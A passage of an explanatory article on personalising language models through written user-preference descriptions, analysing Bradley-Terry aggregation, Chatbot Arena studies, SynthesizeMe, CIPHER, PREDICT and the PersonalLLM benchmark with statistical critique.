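# Personalising language models with written descriptions of a user's preferences

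## Fitting a language model to one person

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using billions of learned numbers called weights. Personalising such a model means fitting its answers to one user, so that two people who type the same question may get different replies. One way to do this without changing the weights is to have another program work out what the user prefers, write it down in ordinary language ("wants short answers in everyday words") and place the text in the prompt, the input that the model reads before it answers. This text is a preference description, which papers in the field also call a persona, profile or summary. It is based on user signals, the raw evidence about a person: choices between answers, past messages, edits and stated wishes.

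### Why ordinary alignment fits an average user

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers align it, which means training it further so that its answers suit its users. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers, and each record is called a preference pair. They pool everyone's pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the main model to write answers that score high.

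The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer a has the score r_a and answer b the score r_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

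The formula has no term for the person who chose. Suppose that 100 people each compare a short answer with a long one. The short answer is worth one point more to 70 of them, and the long answer is worth three points more to the other 30. The short answer then wins about 53% of the pooled votes (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05), which gives a fitted lead of 0.10 points, although nobody in the sample has that preference. The long answer gives higher average satisfaction, by 0.2 points, so the fitted lead has the wrong sign for a developer who wants to maximise it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, trace such reversals to the shape of σ. The curve flattens towards its ends, so a very strong preference yields few more votes than a moderate one.

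*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that more votes of the same sort would not help. If the votes don't identify users, and a user may have cast only one, nobody can sort the voters into groups and fit each group separately. Even where votes are labelled by user, each person has cast few of them. Aiyer and Shao point to a well-known collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

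### How far users really differ

An average misses more when people disagree more. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan tried to measure this disagreement in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), using data from the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site publishes a ranking of models based on the pooled votes. Gârbacea and colleagues kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. For each user, they ranked the models that user had seen, using only that user's votes. They then compared this ranking with the one from everybody's votes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

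Gârbacea and colleagues used two scoring rules to compare the public ranking of models with each user's own ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, the mean correlation was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.10), and 66 of the 115 users had correlations below 0.1. Under Elo, the chess rating system, which starts every model at the same rating and adjusts the ratings of the two models compared after each vote, the mean was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues emphasise the Bradley-Terry result and conclude that the public ranking is "actively misleading" as a guide for most users.

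The lower number is hard to trust because each user saw each model only a few times. The 115 users asked 59 distinct questions each on average, and the study covers 20 models. At roughly one vote per question and two models per vote, a typical user saw each model about six times, and a user with only 25 votes saw it two or three times. Stable rankings usually require far more votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) states that ranking models on database queries alone requires 3,000 to 5,000 votes. In a simulation with more than 20 models, Chiang and colleagues needed 17,200 randomly sampled votes to estimate the Bradley-Terry scores to a precision of 0.3. With very few votes, the Bradley-Terry estimate can fail entirely. Aiyer and Shao note that, for a single pair of models, if one wins every comparison, its best-fitting lead is infinite.

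Random error in a private ranking pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero, so even if a user shared the crowd's taste exactly, their ranking would correlate with the crowd's at well below 1. The standard check is split-half reliability, which involves dividing each user's votes at random into two halves, ranking the models from each half and correlating the two rankings. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full set a reliability of 2r / (1 + r). The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that a noise-free ranking could reach with the user's measured ranking, as in the survey analysis of *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). With r = 0.2, the reliability is 0.33 and the ceiling is 0.58. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, used this check to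 rule out noise as the whole explanation of some near-zero correlations. Gârbacea and colleagues report confidence intervals and significance tests in their main text but no split-half check. The intervals cannot replace it, because averaging over 115 users reduces the uncertainty about the mean but does not correct the pull towards zero in each user's correlation.

The average user's agreement with the crowd is 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry. Both figures come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste cannot explain the gap. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preference, while Elo smooths each user towards the aggregate. But they compute each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so smoothing can only pull the models towards their common starting rating, which contains no information about the crowd's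 ranking. A likelier explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit is unstable when there are few votes, while Elo stays steady because each vote moves a rating by at most 32 points. If so, the Bradley-Terry figure is near zero largely because there were few comparisons, and 0.43 is closer to a lower limit on how far the average user agrees with the crowd.

Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict a user's private scores from the topics and style of the user's questions. Compared with assuming that every user has the average scores, the networks reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, as one would expect if the Bradley-Terry scores were noisier. Both gains are probably overstated, because they come from only 18 held-out users, who were also used to select the network designs.

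*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that some of the disagreement is real. The researchers fitted separate rankings to groups within about 89,000 Arena votes. Groups that shared a language or language family separated the models much more sharply than random groups of votes did, which makes small samples an unlikely explanation. However, the data did not identify voters, so the finding applies to populations and does not show how much two speakers of one language differ. Agreement can also be high when the answers differ plainly in quality. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge Arena contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, the students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time.

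People are also inconsistent when they judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each choice independently follows a settled preference with probability p, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a 68% match rate implies a p of 0.8. This is a rough estimate from a very small sample, but it suggests that even a perfect account of someone's taste would predict only about four in five of their individual choices.

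### A hidden reward and a handful of choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) formalise the task in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Each user u has a reward function R_u, which assigns a value to every possible answer to every prompt. Nobody can observe R_u, often not even the user, who may be unable to put the preference into words. A system can observe only a small set of preference pairs, in each of which the user has picked the answer with the higher R_u. This is a simplification because it makes no allowance for error. If a person gave a different verdict on the same pair three days later, R_u would have to change. The system must estimate R_u from these pairs. It is scored on pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the estimate gives the higher value to the answer the user preferred. Guessing gives 50%.

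An estimate of R_u can rank answers, but somebody still has to write them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, split the whole job into two steps:

z = f(signals)
y = g(prompt, z)

The function f turns the user signals into z, a representation of what the user wants. The generator g takes the new prompt and z and produces the answer y. Because f does not see the new prompt, z can be computed once and reused for every later question. Reusing z relies on an assumption, which Chen and colleagues state explicitly, that a user's core preferences stay fairly stable and do not depend on the particular question. The assumption fits less well for someone who wants short answers about code and long, leisurely ones about history, unless z can represent both preferences.

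A good f is hard to find for two reasons. The more obvious one is that each user provides little data. Ryan and colleagues say that 5 to 15 pairs per user is usual, and the Chatbot Arena users they selected for their experiments had a median of 7. Seven two-way choices can distinguish at most 128 kinds of user, but ten yes-or-no traits (likes bullet points, likes jokes, wants sources and so on) define 1,024. The system therefore also has to rely on assumptions about what people tend to want.

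The other difficulty is preference attribution, working out why the user made a choice. Suppose a user, Ruth, asks how a heat pump works and gets two answers. One is four sentences long and uses everyday words. The other is a page of bullet points full of engineering terms. Ruth picks the short one. She may want brevity, or she may dislike bullet points and be glad of a longer answer in paragraphs. The engineering terms may have put her off, or she may have noticed a mistake in the long answer.

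All of these readings fit Ruth's choice equally well, but they predict different choices on the next question. Offered a brief bulleted answer and a long one in flowing prose, she would take the bullets if she wants brevity and the prose if she dislikes bullets. An unqualified description such as "prefers short answers" would be wrong in the second case. More pairs help only if they vary the features separately, and answers often differ in several features at once. Ryan and colleagues make the same point at a coarser level, noting that without further feedback, a pair does not show whether the user was responding to an answer's content or its style.

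### Ways of building the two steps

Developers can get f and g from an existing model by in-context learning or fine-tuning. In-context learning puts instructions or examples into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training on new examples. Fine-tuning a separate model for every user is computationally infeasible, according to Chen and colleagues, so most recent methods share one model among all users and vary only its input.

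Where training on preference pairs does take place, a common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it, and the positive constant β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. The expression inside σ is a Bradley-Terry score difference, in which an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of π(y | x) to π_ref(y | x). At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making y_c more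 probable relative to y_r. Like the Bradley-Terry fit, standard DPO averages across the people who made the choices, because its loss has no term for who made each one. Including z in the prompt is one way to add that information.

Researchers often replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick which of two answers is better, or better suited to a given user. Judges are cheaper than human raters, but they make mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers that drew on their personal memories with answers that did not. A judge with access to those memories matched the participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and the automatic evaluators chose the personalised answer considerably more often than the participants did. A high win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one method's answer over a baseline's)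 therefore needs careful interpretation when the judge has information about what the personalisation was meant to do.

These methods are called "non-parametric" when they keep information about a user as text in the prompt and learn no numbers for that user. In statistics, the word describes methods that do not fix the form of a distribution in advance, or whose complexity grows with the data. Looking up the most similar past cases is non-parametric in that sense, but a one-paragraph description of Ruth is not obviously so, since it stays a paragraph however many choices she makes and the model that processes it has billions of parameters. "Plug-and-play" means that a method works with an unchanged (frozen) model, including one that outsiders can reach only through an API, an interface that lets programs send it text and get text back. A method can be non-parametric without being plug-and-play,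 for example when developers fine-tune the generator to follow descriptions more closely.

### What should z be?

Researchers mainly use three forms of z. It can be a written description, such as "Ruth prefers brief explanations in plain words". It can be a set of demonstrations, which are Ruth's past choices copied into the prompt, and the generator must then infer what they have in common. Or it can be learned numbers, either a user embedding (a vector that represents Ruth) or an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for her).

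Chen and colleagues argue for the description because any language model can read it, whereas a learned vector works with only one particular generator unless someone does further training to translate it. The disadvantage is that, in describing a demonstration such as the heat-pump choice, f has to choose among the possible interpretations or hedge, while the demonstration itself leaves them all open.

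Methods that use a description differ in what they train. Some train nothing and rely on prompting. Some train the writer, f, so that its descriptions lead to better answers or predictions. Others train the reader, g, to follow whatever description it gets.

The three best-known works in the area have different aims, and their results are not directly comparable. SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues) infers a persona from a real user's preference pairs and uses it to predict that user's further choices. Persona Inference (PI) explains a single comparison by describing a person who would have made that choice, and uses the descriptions in training. PersonalLLM is a test bed of simulated users, and its baseline methods put past examples in the prompt without writing a description.

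## Inferring a written persona without training: SynthesizeMe and its forerunners

The most direct way to obtain f, the step that turns a user's signals into a description, is to prompt an existing language model to write the description, with no training. Each new user requires several model calls and storage for one paragraph. That paragraph works with any model that accepts a prompt, including one accessed through an API.

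Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Fine-tuning a model for every user is expensive. Adapters reduce the cost, but changing the weights may still undo what a company's safety tests established before release. Keeping the model frozen avoids that, although the tests did not cover the model with Ruth's description in its prompt either. Users can also read and correct a written description. If Ruth reads "prefers short answers" and knows that the jargon was what bothered her, she can change the line, which she could not do with a vector of learned numbers. Ryan and colleagues add that such prompts should work better as models improve, since a developer can switch to a stronger model without retraining anything.

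All of this assumes that the model writes an accurate description. Jiarui Zhang's *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs* (2024) reports that early attempts to simply ask a model to turn a user's history into a profile fell short of expectations. A model can write a fluent description of Ruth from almost any set of choices, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the choices support it. SynthesizeMe addresses this by having the model predict Ruth's choices as it reasons and keeping only the reasoning that came with correct predictions.

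### How SynthesizeMe builds a persona

Ryan and colleagues put each user's conversations in date order and split the preference pairs by date. The oldest half become training pairs, the next 20% validation pairs and the newest 30% target pairs, which are used only to measure the procedure's accuracy. If Ruth has made ten choices, she has five training pairs, two validation pairs and three target pairs.

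First, for each training pair, a language model reads the question and the two answers, with no information about Ruth. Following its prompt, it offers one to three speculations about the person who chose, then names the answer that this person probably preferred. The prompt includes the line "It's okay to be wrong, let's explore the space of possibilities." If the guess matches Ruth's choice, the program keeps the pair together with the reasoning, which Ryan and colleagues call a trace. If the guess is wrong, the program discards it.

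The model might reason that someone who asks how a heat pump works is probably a beginner and would like a quick, plain explanation. It picks the four-sentence answer, as Ruth did, so the method keeps the trace. Another of her training pairs has two equally long answers about why bread rises, one in paragraphs and the other in bullet points. The model reasons that most people find a list easier to scan and picks the bullets, but Ruth chose the paragraphs, so the method discards that trace.

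The program runs ten trials of this kind, each on a random subset of the training pairs. To score a trial, it puts the surviving pairs and traces into the prompt as worked examples and counts how many of Ruth's validation choices the model then predicts. The trial that goes forward is

i* = arg max over i = 1, …, 10 of EVAL( BOOTSTRAP(D_train, ∅)_i , D_val ).

BOOTSTRAP is the guess-and-filter routine, D_train and D_val are Ruth's training and validation pairs, and EVAL is the share of validation choices the model gets right. The symbol ∅ means the model starts with no description of her.

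Ryan and colleagues write in one sentence that they "reject reasoning traces that improve prediction on the validation set", but "reject" is almost certainly a slip. Their formula takes the highest-scoring trial, and earlier in the same section they say that the method retains only hypotheses that raise validation accuracy. The README of the published code, SALT-NLP's *SynthesizeMe*, also describes keeping the set of demonstrations with the highest accuracy. The word may be left over from "rejection sampling", their name for the procedure in an appendix.

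The model writes the description in a single call. It receives the pairs and traces from the best trial, with an instruction to build a concise persona covering the user's preferences and anything else it can infer about them. For Ruth, it might write, "A curious non-specialist who likes quick, clear explanations in everyday language."

The program then runs ten more trials with this persona in place of ∅. The model again predicts the user's choices in the training pairs, and the program takes its demonstrations from the set of pairs that does best on the validation choices. The finished prompt contains the persona, the demonstrations, and instructions to act as a personalised reward model for this user and predict which of two new answers the user would prefer. The published package can also return a version of the prompt for writing answers.

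For a user with 11 training pairs and 4 validation pairs, the procedure takes at most about 300 model calls, with 15 in each of 20 trials and one more for the persona. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials improved accuracy but took longer, and settled on ten.

A correct guess is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. With only two answers to choose from, a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time. Several explanations also fit the heat-pump choice, and the filter keeps whichever one the model wrote.

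A more serious problem is that wrong guesses can cause the method to lose the choices that carry the most information about how Ruth's taste differs from the average. When the model knows nothing about Ruth, it can only guess what a typical person who asked her question would like, so a wrong guess means she has departed from that expectation. In the bread pair, for example, the two answers were equally long, so her choice is evidence that she dislikes bullets and cannot reflect a wish for brevity. Ryan and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next fragment, so the same prompt gives the same guess each time. Under their algorithm as written, the bread pair would therefore fail in each of the first ten trials that included it. Such losses could be common, since the judges in their tests predicted users' choices only slightly more than half the time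 when they had no information about the user.

The program can recover some of this material. The prompt may include up to four of the user's pairs as plain examples without reasoning, and these can include discarded pairs. The model also gets another chance in the later trials, where a good persona may correct a wrong guess. But Ruth's persona mentions quick explanations and everyday language, not bullet points, so the model would probably get the bread pair wrong again.

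### Ten trials and a few validation pairs

The program chooses among its trials by their scores on the user's validation pairs. If there are few of these, a useless prompt can win by luck. Take a prompt that predicts no better than a coin. It gets v validation pairs all right with probability 1/2^v, so the best of ten such prompts, if they are independent, gets them all right with probability

1 − (1 − 1/2^v)^10.

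| Validation pairs | One coin-flipping prompt gets all of them right | The best of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 94% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 4 | 6% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

The real numbers are in the top rows of this table. Ryan and colleagues tested the method on users of Chatbot Arena, who had a median of 7 pairs each, and of PRISM, who had a median of 22. PRISM is a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models, often about values and controversial subjects. If 20% of the pairs are used for validation, the typical Arena user has one or two validation pairs and the typical PRISM user has about four.

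Even four may overstate the evidence. PRISM users rated several answers to the same question, and the researchers made every possible pair from those answers. If someone rates A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no new information. The median PRISM user's 22 pairs came from only 14 questions, so a prompt that suits one question may lead to several correct predictions at once.

The selection can also miss a good prompt more often than it finds one. Suppose that one of the ten candidates predicts 70% of Ruth's choices, that the other nine predict 50%, and that the program breaks ties at random. Picking a candidate at random would find the good one 10% of the time. Choosing by the score on one validation pair raises this to 14%, and using four pairs raises it to 27%.

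Inconsistent users make the test even harder. The repeat-judgement study in the previous section suggested that a perfect description of someone's taste would predict about 80% of their individual choices. Such a description would get all four right only 41% of the time, less often than the best of ten prompts that guess at random.

Several things limit the harm from picking the highest-scoring trial. The trials draw on the same few training pairs, so they are far from independent, and ten trials give fewer than ten separate chances of a lucky score. For example, an Arena user with three training pairs has only seven non-empty subsets to draw. If the scores are mostly noise, picking the highest is no worse on average than picking a trial at random. The selection doesn't use the target pairs, so luck on the validation pairs cannot inflate the accuracies that Ryan and colleagues report.

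DSPy, the toolkit on which the researchers built SynthesizeMe, may provide another safeguard. It includes a random search that fits the researchers' description of the trials. The search first scores the prompt with no examples and replaces the current best only when a later candidate scores strictly higher. According to *BootstrapFewShot family*, DSPy's guide to these tools, it also tries two other fixed candidates before the random ones. If SynthesizeMe uses this search, a set of examples cannot displace the plain prompt by tying with it. But if there is only one validation pair and the plain prompt gets it right, no later candidate can score higher, so the search returns a prompt with no examples.

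SALT-NLP goes too far when it claims that SynthesizeMe "stays robust even in extremely low-data settings" because it verifies every intermediate guess against held-out data. The program checks each guess against the user's choice on the same training pair, and it uses held-out pairs only to compare whole sets of examples. It never compares the persona with another persona or with no persona. The same validation pairs also select both the traces the persona is based on and, later, the demonstrations, so a chance fit to those pairs can carry over from one round of trials to the next.

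### The prompt that writes the persona

The wording of the instruction that asks for the persona affects the persona the model writes. Ryan and colleagues call this instruction Θ and tune it with MIPROv2, an optimiser from the same toolkit. MIPROv2 writes many versions of an instruction, pairs them with different sets of worked examples and searches for the highest-scoring combination. Here it generated 20 instructions and 20 sets of examples, and ran 30 trials.

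Ryan and colleagues did this on PRISM, with 280 users for training and 65 for validation. Personas written for training users served as the worked examples. To score a candidate Θ, they used it to write personas for the validation users and measured how much those personas improved a judge's predictions over the same judge without personalisation. The search changes the instruction and its examples but never edits an individual's persona, so a developer can run it once and reuse the result for every later user. They used the same instruction on Chatbot Arena without tuning it again. For smaller models, they recommend the version tuned with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Without training" therefore means that no weights change, although the instruction and examples are chosen using data from a few hundred other people before the method is applied to Ruth.

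Luck affects this selection less than the selection for a single user. With about 23 pairs per user and 30% of them used as targets, the 65 validation users provide roughly 450 pairs for scoring a candidate. The candidate's accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the best of 30 trials can still look a few points better than it is.

The winning instructions are strange. The one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama tells the model to imagine it is a detective investigating "eerie and surreal events", who must build a persona to solve the case. The one for the 3-billion-parameter model begins by telling it to propose an instruction for a language model, which looks like a leftover from the optimiser's own prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version is more sober, but it says the persona should reflect the user's appreciation for "contemporary and modern approaches", interest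 in art, social justice and environmental issues, and struggles with pessimism and hopelessness. These details probably came from particular people in the training data, but the instruction tells the model to find them in every user.

At least one published persona suggests that phrases and themes from the instruction can leak into the output. Ryan and colleagues print the personas that ten models wrote for the same PRISM user, user1118, whose conversations touched on a kale salad, the television series *Welcome to Wrexham* and organised religion. Gemini-2.5-Pro described someone who wants "personalized and interactive responses", appreciates "contemporary approaches", may form views on "creating positive change" and seeks guidance on topics including art. These phrases and themes all appear in the 70-billion-parameter instruction, and neither salad nor football is an obvious source for them.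 The researchers do not state which instruction Gemini received, but the overlap seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

The other personas for user1118 differ on how much detail the user wants. Llama 3.3 70B's persona describes a person interested in cooking, sports and travel who probably likes detailed, practical information and friendly language. Llama 3.1 8B's describes someone who puts usefulness "over elaborate or overly detailed responses". Gemini-2.5-Flash's describes a pragmatic user who dislikes wordiness and AI disclaimers, and GPT-4o-mini's describes one who values balanced discussion from several perspectives. Each model worked from its own surviving traces, so the inputs also differed. Still, all the traces came from one person's choices, and a developer would lengthen this user's answers if they relied on the Llama 70B persona but shorten them if they relied on the Llama 8B one.

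The persona from Llama 3.2 3B is too vague to be part of the disagreement. It describes a user who "values helpful and informative responses", which is true of nearly everyone and so cannot help a judge choose between two reasonable answers.

A fixed list of fields, such as length, tone and format, would at least require the model to describe the user's preference for each. In *SynthesizeMe*, Mindstone's recorded talk on the method, the presenter said the team had found structured formats too brittle because the traits that matter differ between users. Free text has room for unusual traits, but the model can leave out important ones when writing it.

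### Edits, fixed questions and separate components

Earlier systems had already asked frozen models to describe users. They started from different signals and checked the results in different ways.

In guided profile generation, Zhang's method, the model answers a set of narrow questions about the user's history before it writes a profile. Ryan and colleagues quote one about which feature of someone's social media posts is most distinctive: capitalisation, emoji, abbreviation or punctuation. The model then uses the profile to predict the user's later posts or product purchases. A short list of options suits scarce data, because the data has to distinguish between only a few possibilities. For Ruth, a question that offered length, layout and vocabulary would include the right candidates. But the designer has to foresee them. If Ruth had rejected the long answer about heat pumps because of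 a factual mistake, none of those options would fit.

Gao and colleagues infer preferences from users' edits instead of their choices. People often correct a writing assistant's drafts before sending them, so the developer can collect these edits at no cost. An edit can also show more than a choice does. If Ruth turns a bulleted draft into paragraphs but leaves its length and vocabulary alone, it is fairly clear that she objected to the format. Gao and colleagues call their general framework PRELUDE and the algorithm that implements it CIPHER.

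CIPHER measures the user's effort as edit distance, the smallest number of word fragments one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. If the distance is small, CIPHER keeps the description it used for that draft. Otherwise, it asks a frozen GPT-4 to infer a preference that explains the edits. CIPHER stores each description with a vector that represents the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar past documents, merges their descriptions and puts the result in the prompt. A user can therefore have one description for notes on an encyclopedia article and another for an email to a friend.

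In the experiments, GPT-4 also simulated the user. It edited drafts to fit hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful storytelling for news. Over 200 summaries, drafts with no personalisation needed 48,269 units of editing, CIPHER's best version needed 32,974, and an assistant that knew the true preferences needed 6,573. CIPHER thus closed 37% of the gap between no personalisation and full knowledge of the preferences, and 78% of it on emails. These 2024 results come from a simulated user, and the human check was small. Seven people from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73% of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a system that showed the model past edits.

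A single description can serve a user badly when their preferences vary by context. Gao and colleagues also tried an assistant that kept updating one description for all documents. Its summaries needed 57,915 units of editing, more than with no personalisation. The test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers gave their simulated user sharply conflicting tastes for different documents. But SynthesizeMe also writes one persona per user. The presenter in the Mindstone talk acknowledged that its personas tend to depend on context, and suggested keeping several and choosing among them for each question.

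*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) checks its current description of the user's preferences by comparing the user's own text with a candidate that the model writes from that description. If the two differ, the model revises the description to explain the difference and writes a new candidate, up to three times per example. PREDICT also splits each description into components, so that it can drop one without losing the others. For example, "Short answers in everyday words without bullets" becomes separate statements about length, vocabulary and layout.

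A language model then grades each component against several of the user's past texts, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), with 0 for a text that has no bearing on it. After at least two such checks, the program deletes any component whose average is below 0.25. If one of three texts mildly confirms a component (+1) and the others are irrelevant, the average is 0.33 and the component stays. If only one of five does, the average is 0.2 and the component is deleted. This gets more information from each example than SynthesizeMe's validation does, because a single text can support the claim about Ruth's vocabulary and count against the claim about length. However, the score depends on a model's reading of the text, whereas SynthesizeMe compares a prediction with the user's actual choice.

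About three-quarters of PREDICT's reported improvement over CIPHER came from rewording the prompts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rebuilt the PRELUDE tasks after finding that better descriptions in the original were only weakly associated with less editing. GPT-4o both inferred the preferences and played the users. They scored the resulting texts on a scale where 0 is the result with no description and 100 is the result with the true one. Averaged over summaries and emails, CIPHER scored 32 and PREDICT 73. A version of PREDICT without repeated refinement, decomposition or validation, which the researchers describe as conceptually equivalent to CIPHER with different prompts, scored 63. The new ideas therefore added about 10 of the 41 points.

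Validation added 5 points on emails and under 2 on summaries, while splitting descriptions into components made no clear difference to the quality of the texts. The full method used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the stripped-down version.

A simpler method, which put the user's past texts in the prompt as examples instead of writing a description, scored 78, slightly above PREDICT. It did best where the user wanted a definite form, such as a screenplay, which is hard to specify in a few phrases but easy to copy from an example. PREDICT did better on tone, such as sharply critical or intensely emotional writing, and used about a tenth as many tokens when writing a new text. With both the description and the examples in the prompt, the score rose to 91.

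## Showing the model past choices: PersonalLLM and retrieval

Instead of describing Ruth, a developer can copy some of her past choices into the prompt and let the model infer what they have in common. One reason to do this is that a description usually contains less evidence about her than the choices it was computed from, and it can't contain more. If a system stores "likes quick, clear explanations in everyday language" and deletes the bread pair, no later model can infer that she dislikes bullet points.

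Examples also let the system wait for the user's question before deciding what matters. In the two-step framework from the first section, f writes z before anyone knows the next question. A program that selects examples can instead compute z = f(signals, prompt) once the question arrives, so a question about code brings up Ruth's choices about code. Minghang Liu, Qiang Qiu and colleagues (2026) favour past records for similar reasons in *Less Is Personal*. They argue that a stored profile can take a lot of work to update and may lose details that matter for a particular request.

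Imitation can even make preference attribution unnecessary. A model that copies the style of the four-sentence heat-pump answer will be brief, avoid bullets and use everyday words, which suits Ruth whichever of these she cared about. But it will also copy features that didn't matter to her.

All of this assumes that the model can infer the user's preferences from the examples, but it may pick up only their subject matter.

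### Simulated users with known tastes

Despite its name, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing such methods.

PersonalLLM started with 37,919 open-ended prompts from public collections, dropped those longer than 2,400 characters and drew 10,402 at random. It collected an answer to each prompt from each of eight models that were among the best at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In most alignment data, one answer is plainly better and nearly everyone would choose it, but the choice among eight good answers should depend more on taste.

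The users are simulated. Zollo and colleagues took ten public reward models and had each one score every answer. A simulated user i is a set of ten weights that add up to 1, and the value of answer y to prompt x for that user is

R_i(x, y) = w_1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 RM_10(x, y),

where RM_b(x, y) is the score from reward model b. The formula is a concrete version of the hidden reward function R_u. Because the experimenters know it exactly, they can score any new answer as the user would, with no person or LLM judge involved.

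Suppose there are only two reward models. Answer A scores 2 from the first and −1 from the second, and answer B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights (0.7, 0.3) values A at 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 and B at 0.3, and so prefers A. A user with weights (0.2, 0.8) values A at −0.4 and B at 0.8, and so prefers B.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the second model's scores were ten times as large (−10 for A and 10 for B), the first user would value A at −1.6 and B at 3 and switch to B. The published formula does not put the ten models' scores on a common scale, so a model with widely spread scores can determine a user's preference even when that user gives it little weight.

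The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the weights in each set are. A large α gives every user nearly equal weights, so users agree. A very small α puts almost all of a user's weight on one reward model, so the population splits into ten groups.

Zollo and colleagues used a small α, 0.05, in their experiments. The squares of a user's ten weights add up, on average, to (α + 1) / (10α + 1), which is 0.70 at this α. A user's largest weight is never smaller than the sum of that user's squared weights, so on average a single reward model receives at least 70% of a user's weight. A population of 1,000 users therefore consists largely of people whose preferences are close to those of one of the ten reward models.

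### Diversity and realism

Researchers usually simulate users with persona prompting, in which a model judges answers as a described person, such as "a retired nurse from Ohio", would. For comparison, Zollo and colleagues sampled 1,000 personas from the public collection PersonaHub and had one of their ten reward models score the answers for each persona.

The PersonalLLM users disagreed with each other much more than users simulated by persona prompting. Their most popular answer won a majority of votes for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for persona prompting. For roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were at least one user's favourite, compared with 30% for persona prompting.

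Part of this gap comes from the set-up, since ten separately built reward models were always likely to differ more than one model given 1,000 short biographies. A persona in the prompt may also have little effect on a reward model's scores. The comparison therefore shows that this form of persona prompting produces uniform users, but a stronger model might simulate the personas better. More disagreement also isn't evidence of a more realistic simulation, because nobody collected human votes on these prompts to show how much real people would disagree.

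The researchers did compare their simulated users with people on a different task. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions that large samples of Americans have answered. For each question, they scored similarity as 1 minus the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also matched 59 of 60 demographic groups better than those models did.

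This result is weaker than it sounds, because a population with no opinions can score well. Suppose 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of people choose each of a question's four ordered options. If the distance is scaled so that its largest possible value is 1, respondents who pick at random score 0.90. The language models' scores also suggest this. When compared with the answers of Black respondents, OpenAI's small early model ada scored 0.823 and its far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.702, while the PersonalLLM population scored 0.833. A high score shows that the population's answers are spread out in roughly the right proportions, but not that any one simulated user resembles a person, or that users who differ over politics also differ realistically over how they like a heat pump explained.

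Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image collection on which models had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need that skill, but methods that did better on this task also did better on real tasks. A later section covers whether simulated users of this kind favour one method of personalisation over another.

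### Learning from liked and disliked answers

Both PersonalLLM experiments used 1,000 new simulated users with one test prompt each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, answered the prompts, and each user's own formula scored the answers.

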